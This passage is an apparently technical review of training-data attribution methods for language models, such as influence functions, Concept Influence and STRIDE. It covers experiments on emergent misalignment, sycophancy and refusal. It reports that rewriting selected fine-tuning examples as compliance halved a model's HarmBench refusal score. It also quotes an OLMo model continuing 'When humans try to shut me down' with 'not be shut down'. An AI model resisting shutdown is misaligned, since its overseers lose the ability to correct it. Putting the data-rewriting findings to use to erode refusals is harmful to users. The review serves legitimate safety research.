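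Some methods follow the training run step by step, so they don't need to assume that the model has reached a minimum. They estimate what would have happened if *z* had been missing from the one update it took part in. Most of them assume plain gradient descent, although nearly all developers use AdamW, an optimiser that scales each parameter's update separately and carries momentum over from earlier steps. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) corrected this mismatch and compared the estimates with the results of retraining. At the lowest learning rates they tested, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 in GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 in Llama 3.2-1B. At the highest rate for Llama, the corrected method reached only 0.28. The remaining error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in training, so estimates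 are probably least reliable for examples seen early in a long run.

### From a test answer to a direction

Influence functions usually take *f* to be the loss on a particular answer. That suits a question about one answer, but sycophancy can take many forms, and the highest-scoring examples often just share words with the answer chosen. *Concept Influence* replaces the loss with the activation along a direction:

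*f* = *v* · *h*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is the activation at a chosen layer on a test prompt *x*, and *v* is a probe, an SAE latent or a steering vector for the behaviour. The score now estimates how much a training example increased the amount of *v* in the activation.

This links attribution to the activation methods, and two simplifications make the link closer. Let *J* be the matrix that records how each number in the test activation changes with each parameter, and let *J*_z be the same matrix for the training example. The chain rule gives ∇*f* = *J*ᵀ*v* and ∇*L*(*z*) = *J*_zᵀ*g*, where *g* is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. The influence is then

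−*v*ᵀ*J* *H*⁻¹*J*_zᵀ*g*

Replacing *H* with the identity matrix leaves −*v*ᵀ(*JJ*_zᵀ)*g*. Replacing the cross-input matrix *JJ*_zᵀ with the identity as well leaves

−*v* · *g*

Training pushes the activation along −*g*, towards one that makes the training answer more likely. The researchers therefore substitute the difference between the activation on the training answer *y* and the activation on the answer *y*′ that the model would have given by itself:

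*v* · (*h*(*x*, *y*) − *h*(*x*, *y*′))

In these last formulas, *x* is the training prompt. This score is the projection difference, which Anthropic introduced in 2025 for use with persona vectors. A persona vector is a difference in means for a character trait such as evil or sycophancy, and the projection difference measures how much further the training answer lies along it than the model's own answer. The vector filter takes even less computation because it leaves out the model's own answer and scores each example by *v* · *h*(*x*, *y*).

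The two can rank training examples differently. Suppose one training answer measures 7 units along a sycophancy vector and the model's own answer to the same prompt measures 6. For another prompt, the training answer measures 6 and the model's own measures 1. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, but training on the second would change the model more because the gap between the two answers is larger.

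Some of these steps are less safe than others. The cross-input matrix measures how much a parameter change that moves the activation on the training example also moves it on the test prompt. Replacing this matrix with the identity treats training on bad medical advice as transferring to a question about revenge as fully as training on revenge would. The final substitution is a plausible approximation, but it does not follow from the algebra, because the loss gradient need not point towards the activation on the training answer.

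Projection methods also assume that a vector taken from the model before fine-tuning keeps its meaning afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some support for this, since vectors built from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B still steered the finished assistant in the intended direction. However, the vectors kept changing before they settled, and successful steering does not establish that fine-tuning acts through the same direction.

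### Filtering and retraining

*Concept Influence* tested these methods on emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets covering extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" trait, removed those at one end of the ranking, retrained, and had another model score the retrained model for evil from 0 to 100.

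Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the score in every dataset. Training only on the top 10 to 20 percent could make the model more evil than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the score rose from about 1 to about 10. Because the researchers retrained the model each time, these results are causal evidence about groups of examples.

The next table shows what each method computes and how long it took on 1,000 examples. The times for the last two leave out the calculation of the inverse Hessian.

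| Method | Quantity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | Amount of *v* in the training answer | 57 |
| Projection difference | The same, minus the amount in the model's own answer | 142 |
| Influence function | Estimated effect on the loss for test answers | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect on the amount of *v* in test activations | 1,170 |

Concept Influence worked best on the evil trait in Qwen. The projection methods beat ordinary influence functions on the opinion and medical datasets, which resemble the test questions. On the arithmetic dataset, the vector filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples. One would expect a method that ignores how well learning transfers to struggle there. The ranking of methods also depends on the behaviour, since the projection difference did best for sycophancy on the opinion and medical datasets.

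In one case, the fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The researchers grouped the training data by which SAE latents were active. Ordinary influence functions attributed the answer to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence attributed it to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which were mostly in the misaligned half of the data.

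Another experiment used a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 percent that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. Matching the full dataset's instruction-following score with so little data is impressive, but all these evil scores are low, and training on less data would probably have reduced the evil score somewhat whichever examples were kept.

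Filtering has worked much less well on behaviours that nobody planted. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove habits that OLMo models pick up in fine-tuning, such as using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used many attribution methods to select data, but removing that data and retraining had very little effect on most of these habits. A reader who attempted a quick replication disputed the result for bold text, finding that removing the bold formatting from the right examples did help. In the reader's test, the model already used bold 69 percent of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 29 percent in Rosser and Lee's. The reader thought the choice of questions might explain the difference.

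The two sets of results are compatible. In the misalignment datasets, the bad examples make up half the data and differ sharply from the rest. An ordinary habit may come from many examples that each contribute a little, or partly from pretraining, in which case no small group of examples is responsible for it. That could explain why Blank and colleagues saw so little change in sycophancy after removing up to 60,000 suspect examples.

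### Recovering influence from random subsets

Another way to avoid a separate training run for each example is to measure the effects of removing whole subsets and infer which example is responsible. Suppose one of seven examples, numbered 1 to 7, is responsible for an answer. Three measurements are enough to identify it, rather than seven. Subset A contains 1, 3, 5 and 7, subset B contains 2, 3, 6 and 7, and subset C contains 4, 5, 6 and 7. If removing A and removing C each change the answer but removing B does not, the example must be number 5.

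Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, applied this idea to language models. They assume that the effect of a subset is roughly the sum of its members' effects, so that

*y* ≈ *Sw*

where *y* lists the measured effects of the subsets, *w* lists the unknown effects of the examples, and *S* has a 1 wherever an example belongs to a subset and a 0 elsewhere. With far fewer subsets than examples, many different *w* fit. Compressive sensing, a technique from signal processing, picks one by assuming that nearly all the effects are zero. If *k* of *n* examples matter, the number of subsets it needs grows like *k* log(*n*/*k*). For 50 influential examples among 11.4 million, this expression is about 617, and Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets. The expression leaves out a constant factor, so 1,000 may or may not be enough.

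Retraining a language model 1,000 times would still cost far too much, so STRIDE replaces each retraining with a learned shift. It has four steps:

1. Assign every training example to a fixed number of randomly chosen subsets.
2. Keep the model frozen and train a small shift for each subset. A network shared by all the subsets compresses an activation to 32 numbers, and a matrix specific to the subset turns these into a change in the model's predictions.
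3. Run the test prompt with each shift in turn and record the change in loss. These changes form *y*.
4. Find the *w* that minimises ½‖*y* − *Sw*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ|. As in a sparse autoencoder, the second term drives most of the values to zero.

Training the shifts balances three aims. Each shift should improve predictions on the texts in its subset, leave predictions on other texts unchanged, and produce effects that add up across subsets.

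Dagli and colleagues tested the result with the linear datamodeling score. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains that this score measures whether attributions predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. The team trained models of four sizes, built 256 subsets of the pretraining data for each, and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects for 500 test texts. The table gives average correlations for the smallest and largest models, and running times for the largest.

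| Method | 286 million parameters | 1.38 billion parameters | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.167 | 9.9 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | too slow to run | 116.1 |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| LoGRA | 0.113 | 0.114 | 52.3 |

LoGRA is an influence function that uses compressed gradients. GTE measures how similar two texts are without using the model under study, and AirRep trains a similar text encoder to predict influence. Dagli and colleagues estimated the times for LoGRA and AirRep from partial runs.

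STRIDE has the highest correlations, but 0.167 is low. Squaring it suggests that the predictions account for about 3 percent of the variation in the ranks, although chance differences between training runs limit what any method could achieve. In the largest model, a plain search for similar texts also did better than LoGRA, the gradient method, and took a fraction of the time.

The advantage is smaller for fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, STRIDE did better than AirRep on two instruction datasets, Alpaca (0.243 to 0.226) and Tulu (0.161 to 0.151). AirRep did better on FLAN (0.211 to 0.193) and on SafeRLHF, a set of safe and unsafe answers (0.461 to 0.400). The SafeRLHF test used only five subsets, too few to compare the methods reliably.

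### What the learned shifts measure

Dagli and colleagues train each of STRIDE's shifts to predict the text in its subset, without using any retrained models. A shift therefore represents what a small addition to the finished model could learn from those texts, which may differ from what the texts contributed during training. They say that STRIDE has a strong causal basis because they fit the shifts to the results of actual retraining, but this contradicts their own description of the method.

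The difference could matter most for memorised text. If a model already predicts a passage perfectly, a shift cannot improve the prediction, even though removing the passage from training might have had a large effect. AirRep is more closely based on retraining, because its encoder learns from models that researchers have fine-tuned on small subsets.

The shifts also act late in the model. In the main equation they change the logits directly, while in the implementation notes they are added to the residual stream in a middle or late layer. When Dagli and colleagues applied them a third of the way through the largest model, the correlation fell from 0.167 to 0.089. So STRIDE uses activations to predict a training example's influence, but does not show which internal state the example changed.

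STRIDE is trained with the aim that effects should add up, and without this aim the correlation fell to 0.092. The linear datamodeling score also assumes that effects add up, so part of STRIDE's advantage may come from being trained to match the test's assumption. The causal evidence for STRIDE comes from comparing its final predictions with retrained models. In small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain, removing its top-ranked examples also usually lowered the probability of the original answer much more than removing random ones.

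A further check on the language models gave little support. Dagli and colleagues took one training step on the top-ranked examples for a text and compared the resulting change in the text's log probability with the change after a step on random examples. In the largest model, the differences were −0.0025 for the top 10 examples, +0.0055 for the top 20 and −0.0013 for the top 50. The researchers count negative values as success, but by their own formula a negative value means that the chosen examples raised the text's probability less than random ones did.

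They also tested whether attribution can detect leaked exam questions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B on web text containing 100 copies of each of several mathematics problems. The models then solved 82 to 90 percent of the leaked problems but only about a tenth of the others. LoGRA identified the leaked copy in 62.1 percent of cases, STRIDE in 32.6 percent, and the two combined in 74.2 percent.

These rates are far above chance, but the scoring is generous. A copy counts as found if its score is among the 100 highest or the 100 lowest. STRIDE's scores cannot be negative, so its lowest scores are zeros, and a copy rated as having no influence can count as found. In one model examined in detail, LoGRA placed 33 percent of the copies near the top and 27 percent near the bottom, where a score means the example worked against the answer. The two headline figures also come from different sets of models,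 nine for LoGRA and seven for the combination.

A pretrained version of AirRep found 91.9 percent of the copies. Because it was matching identical text, it found them about as often for problems the model had failed to memorise (94.2 percent) as for those it had memorised (89.8 percent). A method can therefore be very good at finding leaked text without providing evidence that the text affected the model.

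Similar doubts apply to individual attributions. Given the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will", OLMo-2-7B continued "not be shut down". STRIDE traced this continuation to advice for federal contractors during a US government shutdown. The visible connection is the word "shutdown", and only retraining the model without the document would show whether it influenced the continuation.

### Testing gradient methods by controlled removal

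Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test in which they could check where a model had learned something. They applied it to GPT-2 models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For a grammatical pattern such as reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself"), the test has three steps:

1. Find all the training sentences that contain the pattern, and train one model with them and one without.
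2. Keep the test sentences that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong. The removed sentences are then the likely source of what the first model knows.
3. Compute influence scores in the first model and count how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contain the pattern.

Each score is the influence on the correct sentence minus the influence on the incorrect one, which should cancel whatever the two have in common. In the largest model, the best influence method reached 86 percent for sentences such as "There are few cars". It reached at most 51 percent for the word order of questions and for words such as "anymore" that need a negative. It reached 30 percent for reflexives, while BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 100 percent. Among the influence methods, K-FAC did best on all four patterns and gradient similarity did worst, so including some information about the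 Hessian helps.

Facts were harder to trace. At most 35 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66 percent mentioned only one, and 22 percent were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

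A retrieved sentence can be relevant without containing the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "himself" belongs with "boy", and many of the other retrieved sentences contained partial clues like this. Facts were also hard to isolate, as removing the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. But the subtraction needs a matched wrong answer, such as "helium" in the hydrogen question, and a flattering essay has none. Without one, the method worked poorly for reflexives and negatives.

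### Form over content

Gradients can also reflect the answer format instead of the behaviour. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote five sets of questions in seven answer formats, including true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured data. They compared the gradients of every pair of datasets across eight models. After correction for noise, the cosine similarity between gradients was about 0.4 for different tasks in the same class of format and about zero for the same questions in different classes of format.

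Practical tools have the same bias. When the target was a multiple-choice test, LESS, a method that picks fine-tuning data by gradient similarity, selected single-letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool. Someone using LESS to find the training data behind a model's answer "(B) hydrogen" might therefore get other multiple-choice questions, whether or not they involved sycophancy.

The gradients may still be correct. If two examples have gradients at right angles, a small training step on one should barely change the loss on the other, and training a model to answer with letters may well improve its other letter answers. Kim and colleagues accept that data in a matching format often raises test scores, but they object to treating high similarity as evidence of a shared skill. To trace a behaviour rather than a format, an investigator can write the test cases in several formats,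 or use a direction in place of an answer, provided the direction does not contain the same confound.

Different families of method also rank training data differently. In *Concept Influence*, scores from methods that use a vector correlated more strongly with one another than with scores from ordinary influence functions, even when the vector method also used gradients. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could exploit such disagreements by choosing the method that supports their preferred claim.

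### Deleting examples and rewriting them

An influence score predicts what will happen if an example counts for more or less in training, so the natural way to test the score is to change the example's weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried this with a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by influence for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They then retrained the models after deleting or double-counting examples from either end of the ranking, taking 2.5 percent of the data from each end.

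The effects were weak and inconsistent, no better than with random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a steady trend either. But when Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions and replaced the answers with refusals to guess, the models declined unanswerable questions much more often. Replacing the answers with confident ones had the opposite effect. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than those from rewriting random examples.

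The same contrast appeared in OLMo2-7B's refusals of harmful requests. The first column of results shows the score on HarmBench, a test of such refusals, after changing the examples that supposedly helped the model refuse. The second shows the score after the same change to random examples. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
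| Count twice | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught the model to refuse lowered its score less than deleting random ones did. Counting the supposed refusal examples twice also lowered the score, and rewriting them as compliance halved it. Rewriting them as refusals worsened the model's score on XSTest, which measures whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

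Luo and colleagues also chose examples by projecting their activations onto a direction for unanswerability. Rewriting these examples as confident answers worked about as well as rewriting the influential ones. Rewriting them as refusals had little effect, probably because many already contained refusals. Projection finds text where a concept is present, whereas an influence score can also find questions where the concept is relevant but the answer ignores it.

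Influence scores are useful for deciding which training examples to change, even where they poorly predict the effect of removing those examples. This usefulness does not show that the selected examples caused the original behaviour. Rewriting an example trains the model on a new answer, so the effect depends on that answer, and leaving the original example out may still change nothing.
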